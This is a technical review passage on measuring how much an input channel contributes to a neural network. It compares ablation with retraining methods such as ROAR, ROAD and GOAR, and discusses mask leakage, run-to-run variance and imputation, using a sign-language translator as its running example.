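O'Connor and Andreas's ablated model was at a disadvantage because its altered input was unfamiliar. Their retrained models seem to have trained reasonably well, apart from some overfitting that made the reduced text look better than it should. Both problems tend to make the measured harm greater under ablation than after retraining.

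In the video model, both influences were reversed. The missing signal barely disrupted the average of the remaining ones, and the new models trained badly by at least one measure. Li and Torralba give no indication that they removed signals during training, yet their model handled the missing signal much better than Jain and colleagues' ResNet handled black squares. Novelty alone is therefore a poor predictor of harm. The ASL translator retrained without faces showed the same reversal on wh-questions.

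Redundancy protected the ablated video model but not the ablated language model. The video model's average let it rely on hand force when muscle activity was missing. The language model had no comparable way to use a list of nouns, although the retrained model showed that the nouns contained most of what it needed.

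## Masks that give away the answer

Li and Torralba removed the same signal from every training example. Interpretability researchers also retrain networks on images that are each missing different pixels, and the position of the missing pixels can then reveal the right answer.

These researchers are usually testing attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a network's output. Integrated gradients, which Sazonov and colleagues applied to Uni-Sign, is one. Nobody knows the correct scores for a deep network, so a common test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall because an image with holes in it is strange, as it did with Jain and colleagues' black squares.

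### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining as the solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with an average colour, trains a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and tests it on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour.

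They applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks on each altered dataset. They tested 18 attribution methods, many variants of one another, and also ran a test that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. In total, they made 540 altered datasets and trained 2,700 networks.

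Their results for random pixels clearly show why retraining is needed. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. So about 13 points of the 76-point fall come from lost information, and 63 come from the mismatch between the altered images and the original network's training data.

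The results for attribution methods were more surprising. Hooker and colleagues tested three basic ones:

- The plain gradient measures how much the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel.
- Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network.
- Integrated gradients here uses a black image as its neutral baseline.

All three methods did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every removal rate. New networks classified images better from the pixels these methods ranked lowest than from pixels chosen at random.

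SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image, but left the reason for future work.

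ROAR was first checked on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried a signal and all shared a strong source of noise. The check used a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 features without signal at the top. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

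But the fall without retraining at least partly reflected the original model's reliance on the 12 features, which a linear model can use to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The retrained model did not need them because the four remaining features were enough to cancel the noise.

### How the outline reveals the class

In ROAR, the original network predicts a class from the complete image. The attribution method then selects the pixels that contributed most to that prediction, so the selection depends on both the image and the predicted class. The researcher paints those pixels a single colour, which makes their outline easy to detect. The new network trains on thousands of these images with the correct labels, and can learn which outlines go with which class.

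*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task in which a network decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so when ROAR removes the marked pixels, the hole is on the left whenever the answer is "left". A new network trained on these images can get the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the attribution method poorly.

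To separate the two sources of information, they use mutual information, which limits how accurate a classifier can be. Call the class Y, the mask (the record of which pixels were removed) M, and the altered image X′. The mask and the altered image together carry a certain amount of information about the class. One can add it up by starting with the image and then counting what the mask adds, or by starting with the mask and then counting what the image adds. Setting the two totals equal and rearranging gives:

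I(X′; Y) = I(X′; Y | M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y | X′)

The left side is the information available to the retrained network, which ROAR's accuracy score reflects. On the right, I(X′; Y | M) is the feature information, or what the surviving pixels add once the mask is known. I(M; Y) is the mask information, or what the mask alone reveals about the class. I(M; Y | X′) is what the mask would add once the altered image is known. Rong and colleagues call this term the mitigator because it offsets the mask information.

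If the holes have a distinctive colour, anyone can recover the mask from the altered image. The mask then adds no information beyond what the image already contains, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full. In the left-or-right task, with both sides equally common, the answer carries one bit of information. The mask supplies all of it and the surviving pixels add nothing, so the retrained network still has one bit, as much as before the removal.

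Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns. It reached almost 80% accuracy on masks from the most revealing attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs and 10% for guessing. Another small network distinguished painted pixels from original ones with almost no errors, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

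Their conclusion that the surviving pixels hardly matter to the evaluation is too strong. The feature information term measures only what the pixels add to the information in the mask. If the pixels and the mask both indicate "horse", this term is small even if the pixels alone would have been enough to identify the class. The experiment does show a serious problem for ROAR, because a network could score well on its altered images without using any surviving pixels.

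### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to recover by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, their values depend on each other, so the software solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages. The small network that had detected painted pixels almost perfectly detected these much less accurately.

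Filling in the removed pixels by interpolation made the rankings more consistent. A researcher can remove the most relevant pixels first, in which case a good method should make accuracy fall quickly, or the least relevant first, in which case accuracy should fall slowly. When Rong and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two orders gave rankings of eight attribution methods with a correlation of −0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last among related methods in one order and first in the other. With interpolated pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61.

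Interpolation also brought the rankings with and without retraining much closer together. Their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD ("remove and debias"). Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes it because standard deletion tests can leak information through the pattern of missing pixels.

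These correlations compare rankings, not the sizes of the falls, so they do not show that mismatch cost had disappeared. The method also depends on neighbouring values being similar, which is true of adjacent pixels in photographs (their correlation in CIFAR-10 is 0.89) but not of most tables of data. It would be little help with a missing face channel, which leaves no pixels to interpolate from.

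### Smoothing improves the score

Agreement between tests is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found one that affects both ROAR and ROAD. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a researcher blurs an attribution map without consulting the network it describes, then for any given image the blurred map can contain no more information about the network than the original did. If ROAR measured that information, blurring should never improve a map's score.

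In practice, smoothing nearly always improved the score. Song and colleagues applied two smoothing filters to nine maps on three image datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Smoothing lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. For ROAD, the counts were 76 and 78. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, though some of the differences were small and the comparisons share datasets and networks.

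They also constructed an example in which attribution maps score better after losing all information about the model. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the class is the colour of the first pixel. The attribution map marks one pixel as important, and which one it marks depends on the model. When the map marks the second pixel, removing that pixel leaves the class visible in the image. If the researcher then processes every map so that it always marks the first pixel, the maps no longer depend on the model, but removing the marked pixel always destroys the class information, so the ROAR score improves. The score can therefore improve because a map marks pixels that matter in the data, whether or not the model relies on them.

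The data processing inequality is weaker evidence against a benchmark in realistic cases. A noisy attribution map, like Xu and colleagues' encrypted messages, may contain the right answer in a form that picking the highest-scoring pixels can't recover, and blurring the map may make it recoverable. So a better score after smoothing does not prove that the benchmark is wrong.

A simpler experiment avoids this difficulty. Song and colleagues removed either random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds. Neither choice depends on a model, so neither deserves a better score. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent.

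| Share of image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation. This is probably because a scattered pixel's neighbours carry nearly the same information, while a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. Across attribution methods, the patchiness of the map accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal rate. ROAD's interpolation doesn't correct this and may make it worse, because averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel much better than the middle of a large hole.

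Song and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from mask leakage, and the two can affect the score in opposite ways. A compact hole improves the score by removing more of the image, but its outline may lower the score by revealing more about the class. They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside ROAR scores, and don't advise abandoning the method.

### Why the basic methods lost to random rankings

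The preference for compact holes probably helps explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects, did so well. But it does not explain why the basic methods did worse than random. Random pixels are about as scattered as a mask can be, so the shape of the holes should have given the basic methods an advantage.

Mask leakage is one possible explanation, because a random mask reveals nothing about the class and an attribution mask may reveal a lot. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) offer another in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Attribution scores can be negative, meaning that a pixel counted against the predicted class. Suppose a patch of fur raises a network's score for "dog" slightly but its score for "wolf" a lot. The final probabilities must add up to one, so the fur lowers the probability of "dog" and gets a negative attribution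 score, even though it is part of the dog. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, so it leaves the fur in place, and a new network can learn from it.

In their example, Cai and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose which 90% of the pixels to remove. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, the retrained accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal, as it should be for a useful attribution method. This fits Hooker and colleagues' results, where squaring the scores of the basic methods, which also removes the sign, made them slightly better than random removal.

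The two explanations are compatible, and neither group measured how much each contributes. In both, the new network learns from information that the researcher meant to remove or did not realise was still there. ROAR's conclusion about the basic methods is therefore much weaker than it first appeared. This does not affect its evidence that accuracy drops sharply when networks are tested on altered images without retraining.

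### Pixels as the unit of removal

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing individual pixels at all. An image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and deleting a pixel moves the point along one of those axes. But the difference between two classes may lie in a diagonal direction that involves many pixels. If either of two pixels is enough to separate the classes, ROAR has to remove both before accuracy falls. If the axes are rotated so that one of them lies along the diagonal, removing a single coordinate is enough, so the score changes even though the data are the same.

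ROAR also removes each pixel completely or leaves it alone, so it can miss differences between attribution methods. If one method scores the two pixels 1 and 2 and another scores them 2 and 1, ROAR has to remove both pixels in either case, and the methods tie even if only one has the proportions right. Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data by adding increasing amounts of noise to the true direction. ROAR and ROAD gave all the versions the same score.

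GOAR instead subtracts the whole attribution map from the image, a little at a time. This reintroduced the leak, because the subtracted map left a faint pattern and retrained networks classified images by it, so every attribution method seemed worse than random. Park and colleagues had to clean each image with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it to make the image look more natural. With this step, GOAR separated the noisy versions correctly. On a table of census data where the correct attributions were known, its scores correlated at +0.97 with one measure of correctness, while ROAR's correlated at −0.75. However, Cai and colleagues point out that using a generative model makes it hard to know exactly what has been removed.

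Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels. The same reasoning applies to channels. Someone who asks what the face contributes to a translation has already chosen the face as the unit, so they don't need a rotated axis that combines face and hand.

In their taxonomy of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call ROAR and its companion test "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because they control for distribution shift. They list the computation retraining requires as the main limitation. Their praise is fair relative to deletion tests that don't retrain, but mask leakage is a more serious limitation because more computation wouldn't fix it.

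### When removing a whole channel leaks

Most of these problems disappear when the researcher removes the same channel from every example. If every frame of every video has an identical grey face crop, M never varies, so it cannot carry information about the answer, even though the crop is easy to detect. Both mask terms in Rong and colleagues' equation are then zero, which leaves only the feature information. The same reasoning applies to the sensor signals that Li and Torralba left out.

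The leak can return if the mask follows a face detector. To grey out a face in the original video frame, software has to find the face, and the patch then moves with it. The patch would shift from side to side during the headshake that marks negation, and grow as the signer leaned forward. Karabüklü and colleagues note that a tilt of the head can also mark wh-questions. A new translator could therefore learn some of the grammar from the patch. A patch that traced the lips would leak more, because its outline would open and close with the mouth. Cropping and resizing the face first, then greying the whole crop, avoids the leak.

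The timing of a mask can also give away information. If the software hides a hand only in the frames where it detects one, the pattern of hidden frames shows when each hand was in view. In text, replacing each name with a blank of the same length reveals how long the name was. The problem occurred naturally in Howard and colleagues' malware files, where the assembly code was missing more often from malicious programs. Removing the code from every file would also remove that clue.

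Traces in another channel, such as the wrist positions in SHuBERT's body pose, are harder to avoid. They are redundancy between channels, not a leak through the mask, and are a problem only if the researcher claims to have removed all information about the hands. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes* (2026) reports that SHuBERT with only the body pose always predicted the most common handshape, while SHuBERT with only the hands did about as well as with all channels. This suggests that wrist positions reveal little about handshape, although a model that always gives the same answer may have trained badly.

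Any of these clues lowers the loss of the retrained model. The information cost is then too small and the mismatch cost too large, so the channel looks less necessary than it is and the ablation looks more misleading. Rong and colleagues' test with masks alone is an easy way to check for leaks. For sign language, a researcher could train a model on only the position, size and timing of the grey patches. If it could tell questions from statements better than chance, the patches would be leaking information about the answer.

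## How a retrained model differs from the one under study

Even when no mask gives away the answer, controlled rearing tests a different model from the one under study. A translator trained without faces has different weights from the original and may read signing differently. Jain and colleagues consider this a more pressing drawback of ROAR than the computation retraining requires. They call the new network a surrogate and warn that findings about it might not hold for the original.

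One of their own experiments suggests that the worry is realistic. They used LIME to list the image regions that mattered most to a vision transformer, then removed those regions and counted how often its answers changed. The answers changed most often when they used the transformer's own lists, less often with lists from a second transformer that had the same design but a different random start, and very rarely with lists from a ResNet. So two networks can share a design and a training set and still depend on somewhat different parts of the same picture. A network trained on altered pictures might differ even more.

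Retraining a model without an input tests how much information that input adds, regardless of how the original model used it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) distinguishes how much a given model relies on a variable from what happens when a researcher fits one model with the variable and another without it. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leave-one-covariate-out does not hold the model fixed. With squared error, this does no harm if both fitted models converge on the best possible predictors, because what the variable adds to those predictors doesn't depend on the original model.

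A retrained model is the better guide for some purposes, such as choosing which inputs to collect. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that altering any input that a fixed model uses will worsen its performance, even if that input adds nothing to the others. Its example is gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Suppose one input is a combination of two others and separates the outcomes better than either of them alone. The first tree will split on the combination, so removing it from the finished model hurts performance, even though a retrained model could work from the other two.

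But the reply doesn't help with claims about reliance, and Karabüklü and colleagues make several. They want to know whether this translator depends on the hands and misses cues from the face. A retrained translator supports only one inference about reliance. Suppose the original has a loss of 1.0, and the best model of the same design without the face has a loss of 1.2. The original must be using the face, because a model that ignored it could do no better than 1.2. Equal losses wouldn't show that the original ignores the face, since a model can rely on a channel it could have done without, like one of two identical thermometers. The inference also fails if 1.2 is only what a badly trained model achieved, so it matters how the new model's training differed from the original's, apart from the missing information.

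### Compensation

A model trained without a channel can learn to get the same information from the others. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* shows this with the correlated features x₁ and x₂, which shuffling had made seem more important than they were. Every measure that involved fitting a new model gave them lower importance as their correlation rose, because the new model could use one in place of the other.

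Further training can make up for the loss of units a network depended on. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, studied an image network that recognised 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. They tested which filters in its last convolutional layer each task depended on, and used the name "face units" for the 20% that mattered most for recognising faces. Switching off the face units cut face recognition from 92.54% to 30.45%. Miao and Dobs then trained the network further from its existing weights with the face units still off, and face recognition returned to its original level or better. It also recovered when they kept both the face and object units off.

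They did not identify which units took over. The object units don't seem to have done so, because removing them after the recovery harmed object recognition about as much as it had in the original network. That evidence is indirect, since a unit could serve both tasks. Some of the improvement beyond the original accuracy may come from the extra training.

The face units were internal, so the result does not carry over directly to input channels. With those units off, the network still received all the information in the photographs and only had to process it differently. Greying out a signer's face removes information, and a new translator can recover only the part that the hands and body repeat, however much it reorganises.

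The experiment does show that a large fall in performance under ablation is weak evidence that the ablated units are necessary. The original network depended on its face units to recognise faces, but that does not mean a network of this design needs them. A retrained translator could lead to the opposite mistake. If it learned to follow the wrists closely because it had no face to work from, that would be poor evidence that the original translator followed the wrists.

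### Training signals that disappear with the channel

Training with one channel can also improve how a model uses the others, as the mouth might with handshapes, and a model trained without that channel loses this benefit. Machine-learning researchers use this effect deliberately in "learning using privileged information", where extra input is available in training but not afterwards. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using biopsy results to train an image classifier for rapid screening, when no biopsy will be available for new patients.

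The standard method, SVM+, is a version of the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. An ordinary support vector machine lets some training examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and records the size of each violation. SVM+ uses the privileged information to predict these violations, which indicate how hard each example is. This makes the boundary less likely to bend around a few confusing cases. The finished classifier doesn't use the violations, so it works just as well without the privileged information.

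The main benefit of privileged information is faster learning. According to *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026), the error of ordinary supervised learning often shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but with suitable privileged information and under certain conditions it can shrink in proportion to 1/n. Halving the remaining error then takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many.

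Bokov and colleagues compare a learner that always has the extra input, one that has it only in training, and one that never has it. The three learners' losses correspond roughly to A, B and C in the earlier notation. The potential value of the extra input is C − A, the information cost. The benefit that remains when the input is no longer available is C − B, the mismatch cost with its sign reversed. Researchers in this field therefore hope that the retrained model will do worse than the ablated one, a result that looks like a failure in a study of ablation.

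B depends on a rule for turning a model that expects the extra input into one that works without it. One good rule is to average the model's predictions over the probable values of the missing input, given the rest of the item. Using a grey patch is much cruder, and Bokov and colleagues point out that a bad enough rule can discard everything the model learned from the extra input.

Privileged information can also be unhelpful during training. *PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, cites evidence that more informative extra inputs do not always produce better models and can bias their solutions. Bokov and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason. An extra input lets a model fit the training data more closely, but it also gives the learner more possibilities to choose between. Their guarantee on the error of a model that keeps the extra input improves only if

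reduction in training loss > increase in complexity / λ

where complexity measures how far the learner has moved from its assumptions before training, and λ sets how much weight it gives to the data. If the channel is uninformative, the complexity can cost more than the better fit is worth.

The translator retrained without faces could have done so much worse than the ablated one on wh-questions because it lost a training signal. The sentences in each pair are questions that differ only in the question word, as in "When did father arrive home?" and "How did father arrive home?" Lowered eyebrows mark both, so they do little to distinguish them, but a signer might mouth the question word. The original translator could have used mouthing during training to learn which hand sign meant "when", and still recognised the sign after the face was removed. The retrained translator had to learn the signs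 without mouthing.

Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the gap should persist across training runs and shrink as the training data grow, because seeing the mouth would mainly have reduced the number of examples the translator needed. If the low score came from an unlucky run instead, training again from a new random start should remove most of the gap. The explanation also does not easily account for the conditionals that the hands help to mark, where the translator trained without faces did far better than the original. The same uncertainty applies to Li and Torralba's video model, whose retrained versions all did worse than the ablated one.

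A channel can influence training without being an input. *Privileged Contrastive Pretraining for Multimodal Affect Modelling* (2025) describes a common arrangement for models that predict people's emotions. A "teacher" model learns from footage of a video game and detailed records of the game, while a "student" model receives only the footage. Training rewards the student for giving the right answers and for matching the teacher's predicted probabilities, so the game records still help shape the student's weights. Faces would likewise help shape the weights of a translator that received no faces as input but had to predict face clusters in training.

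### Retraining only part of a model

Modern models often include components already trained on complete data, like the image network and the language model in the sign language translator. Researchers who remove a channel have to choose which components to retrain, and the ones they don't retrain can affect the result.

Haro, Smalt and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Model of Hearing-Impaired Speech-in-Noise Perception*, measured how much this choice can matter. They used a simulation of the inner ear and auditory nerve to turn recordings of spoken digits into patterns of nerve activity, and trained a network to identify the digits from the activity of a simulated healthy ear. They then simulated several kinds of hearing damage and compared the network's performance with no further training, with further training of the last layer only, and with further training of every layer.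 They repeated each condition on ten splits of the data.

In the most severe case, the damage affected the ear's sensitivity, many of its nerve fibres, and a reflex that helps to suppress noise. The network initially recognised about 40% of digits when the speech and noise were equally loud. With further training, the results were:

| Layers retrained | Speech and noise equally loud | Noise 20 decibels louder than speech |
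|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Improved quickly, then levelled off below healthy-ear accuracy | Never fully recovered |
| All layers | Recovered to healthy-ear accuracy after about a million examples | Did not fully recover |

The fully retrained network shows that the damage left enough information to recognise digits at equal loudness. Someone who had retrained only the last layer would have concluded that the damage had destroyed that information, because the last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers compute, and those layers had learned from a healthy ear. When Haro and colleagues let every layer change, the first layer changed the most.

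In heavier noise, even full retraining did not completely restore healthy performance. Some of the information was probably lost, although more training or a better network might have helped. When Haro and colleagues disabled only the noise-suppressing reflex, partial retraining restored healthy performance at every noise level, as did full retraining.

Although the experiment updated all the weights, every network had first learned from a healthy ear, so this was not controlled rearing in the strict sense. It cannot show how a network would do if it had received only damaged signals from the start. Such a network would have no earlier learning to undo, but it would also lack anything the others had learned from the clearer signals.

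Pretraining creates a similar problem in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Recognition of Sign Language Handshapes*, where SHuBERT did about as well with only the hands. The encoder had already trained on all four channels, and the experiment hid the face and body with a marker that SHuBERT had learned to treat as missing input. The result shows that the trained encoder can recognise handshapes without the face, but not that an encoder could have learned the task equally well without ever receiving faces.

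The difference could be large, because handshape accuracy was 14.2 percentage points lower without pretraining on one dataset and 6.6 lower on another. Most of the benefit of pretraining probably came from the hands, but the experiment removed all pretraining at once, so it cannot show how much the face contributed. Measuring that would require pretraining SHuBERT without faces and then repeating the test, which is closer to what Karabüklü and colleagues did.

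### Variation between training runs

Because scores vary between training runs, a single retrained model may be unusually good or bad. *xplainfi* (2026), a guide to software for measuring feature importance, recommends refitting several times when training involves chance. The handshape paper takes a similar approach, and the gap between its hands-only and all-channel models was within the reported standard deviation. This is the closest published comparison to the sign language study, but it concerns handshapes rather than translation, and its encoder kept the same pretraining throughout.

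Better measurements come from small language models, which take little enough compute to train many times. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of everyday speech recorded in the homes of young children. They drew three samples of 100,000 words for each of 16 children and trained three models on each sample, each with a different random seed, for a total of 144 models. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

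For all 16 children, Feng and Frank's models predicted new speech from the child's own home better than speech from the other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. But when they tested the models on grammar, the variance between children was only about 0.13 times the variance between samples and training runs. If they had trained only one model per child, they could easily have mistaken an accident of training for an effect of the child's surroundings.

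This is relevant to the sign language study because the grammar test also scores models on pairs of similar sentences. It has 46,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs contributes little error, about 0.2 percentage points if the pairs were independent. Most of the remaining variation must come from the training text and the random seed, so adding test items cannot reduce it.

Loss varies less between runs than accuracy does, but removing information may also change it only slightly. When Feng and Frank reran one recipe in 60 cases to check that they could reproduce their results, the loss typically changed by less than 0.001 and at most by 0.014. That is negligible for most purposes, but it is about as much as distant words improved the loss of Khandelwal and colleagues' language model, so a researcher looking for effects of that size would need several runs.

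The obvious reason researchers train large models only once is the amount of computation required. Feng and Frank's project took roughly 430 processor hours for about 5,100 training runs. Training SHuBERT once, for seven days on eight processors, takes about 1,340 processor hours. The processors may not be comparable, but one SHuBERT run probably takes more computation than Feng and Frank's whole project. Three runs each for the original translator and the two retrained ones would take about nine weeks on the same eight processors, not counting any training with the language model.

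### Tuning and overfitting

Retraining more times does not correct the bias from training settings that suit one input better than another. If the original settings work less well for a translator trained without faces, every new run will fall short in much the same way, and the average will be precise but misleading.

Feng and Frank show that a fixed set of training options can be a poor choice. They used one set throughout their main experiments, then compared it with seven alternatives in 20 combinations of training text, model size and amount of text. The original set was never the best. In 14 of the combinations, the best was the set with the longest training and the strongest measures against overfitting.

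Tuning also changed their conclusion about how much data the networks need to do better than a much simpler model that counts short sequences of words. On the children's transcripts, the networks needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words with the original recipe, but between 400,000 and 800,000 with tuned recipes. A fair comparison between two inputs would use the same amount of tuning for each, such as trying the same eight recipes for both and choosing the best with data kept out of the final test.

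Reusing the original model's training recipe tends to make the missing channel look more valuable than it is. Removing the channel can also reduce overfitting, which makes the channel look less valuable than it is. O'Connor and Andreas suspect this happened when one of their language models improved with part of its context removed. It is usually impossible to tell from the final scores which effect was larger.

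### Matched removal

A researcher can control for some of these differences by training a second new model on data with something else of the same size removed. Feng and Frank did this when they asked what a child's own speech contributes to a model trained on conversations from the child's home. Deleting the child's utterances leaves less text to train on, which would probably harm the model no matter whose speech was deleted. So they compared deleting the child's speech with deleting an equal amount of speech chosen at random.

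They did this for the 10 children with enough recorded speech. For each child they trained models in both conditions with three random seeds, and compared models that shared a child and seed. The table gives the averages. The first two rows give prediction error in bits per word, where lower is better, and the last two give percent accuracy on two grammar tests.

| Test | Child's speech removed | Same amount removed at random |
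|---|---|---|
| Conversations from all the homes | 9.761 | 9.504 |
| Conversations from the child's own home | 8.845 | 8.562 |
| Grammar, first test (Zorro) | 57.89 | 58.02 |
| Grammar, second test (BLiMP) | 52.02 | 52.25 |

Removing the child's speech raised the error on conversations from all the homes by 0.257 bits per word, making perplexity about 20% higher. The increase appeared for all 10 children. If the two kinds of removal were equally harmful, the chance of all 10 differences going the same way would be about one in 500. The grammar scores hardly differed.

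Both groups of models were trained on the same amount of text, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference, and an unlucky run is unlikely to, because training was repeated with different seeds. But the corpus was still filtered, and the test conversations presumably included children's speech, which the first group had seen much less of in training. Part of the 0.257-bit difference may therefore come from unfamiliarity with how children talk, and the rest from having learned less from their speech about the conversation around it. Scoring only the adults' words would help to separate the two.

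Removing a channel needs a slightly different control, because it reduces the amount of input in each training example, not the number of examples. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* describes an earlier test in which Lucas Mentch and Giles Hooker shuffled a feature before training the second model instead of deleting it. Both models then had the same number of inputs, which made the fitting equally complex and the predictions easier to compare. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) repeats the warning that tests of this kind can produce spurious results when the researcher drops the feature.

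For the sign language translator, this would mean training a model on videos that each had the face from another video. The face channel would have its usual size and variety but would carry almost no information about the sentence. If this model scored about the same as the one trained on grey faces, the amount of input probably wouldn't explain why both did worse than the original. If it scored lower than the grey-face model, it had probably learned accidental connections between the borrowed faces and the translations, and the grey-face model would better show what the real faces contribute.

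## Alternatives to full retraining

Retraining takes a long time when there are several channels to remove. The sign language translator has four, so there are 14 ways to remove some but not all of them. At about seven days per run, retraining SHuBERT for each would occupy eight graphics processors for 14 weeks. Other designs save most of that time by replacing the removed channels with realistic values or by training one model to work with many combinations of missing channels. However, these designs do not all estimate the same quantity.

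### Filling the gap with likely values

In conditional imputation, the researcher leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second model, the imputer, to generate likely values of the missing channel from the remaining channels. For each test item, the researcher draws several values from the imputer, runs the original model on each, and averages the predictions. For the translator, the imputer would generate faces that might accompany the signer's hands, and the researcher would average the translator's probabilities for each English sentence.

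If both models are perfect, the result is the same as the best possible prediction without the channel. Call the outcome Y, the missing channel Z and the remaining channels W. Suppose the original model always predicts the true average outcome for its inputs, E[Y | W, Z]. Averaging over the values of Z that go with W gives:

E[ E[Y | W, Z] | W ] = E[Y | W]

This is the law of iterated expectations. By the same rule, the average mark in a school equals the average of the class averages, weighted by class size. The right side is the best prediction of Y from W under squared error, because any prediction that differs from it by d has an expected error larger by d². Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, give the version for models that predict probabilities:

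p(y | w) = ∫ p(y | w, z) p(z | w) dz

The product inside the integral is the probability of y and z together, given w. Adding it up over every z gives the probability of y given w.

In the earlier example with two correlated inputs, the original model predicts X₁ + X₂, and X₂ is 0.9X₁ on average for a given X₁. Averaging its predictions over likely values of X₂ therefore gives 1.9X₁, the same as the retrained model's prediction, and the loss is 0.19 instead of 1. The version of the model that adds 3 when its inputs are far apart also behaves normally, because a likely X₂ is almost never that far from X₁. Averaging thus removes both parts of the extra loss from the mismatch without changing the weights.

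Imputing the missing channel also keeps the measurement from showing how much the model relies on that channel. With the two identical thermometers, a good imputer fills in the second reading by copying the first, so even a model that uses only the second thermometer performs just as well as before. Although this design runs the original model, its ideal result is therefore an estimate of C, the loss of a model retrained without the channel.

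### When imputation goes wrong

Imputing a channel without using the others brings back the mismatch. For example, drawing X₂ from the whole dataset and averaging the predictions gives a prediction of X₁ and a loss of 1, the same as setting X₂ to zero.

Replacing a missing value with a single best guess can also fail, even if the guess takes the other channels into account. Suppose the value is −1 or 1, equally often, and the outcome is its square, which is always 1. Given the average value, 0, the model predicts 0, but averaging its predictions for −1 and 1 gives the right answer. Averaging over only a few draws adds noise. In the correlated example, the loss is 0.38 with one draw and about 0.21 with ten.

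Averaging predictions over imputed inputs partly cancels the original model's errors that vary with the missing channel, but it leaves the other errors in place. The sign language translator picks the statement over the yes/no question almost every time, and it would probably do so whichever faces the imputer supplied. If a model is overconfident, giving 90% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time, the average can be overconfident too. A better-trained model without the channel might then beat the imputed predictions.

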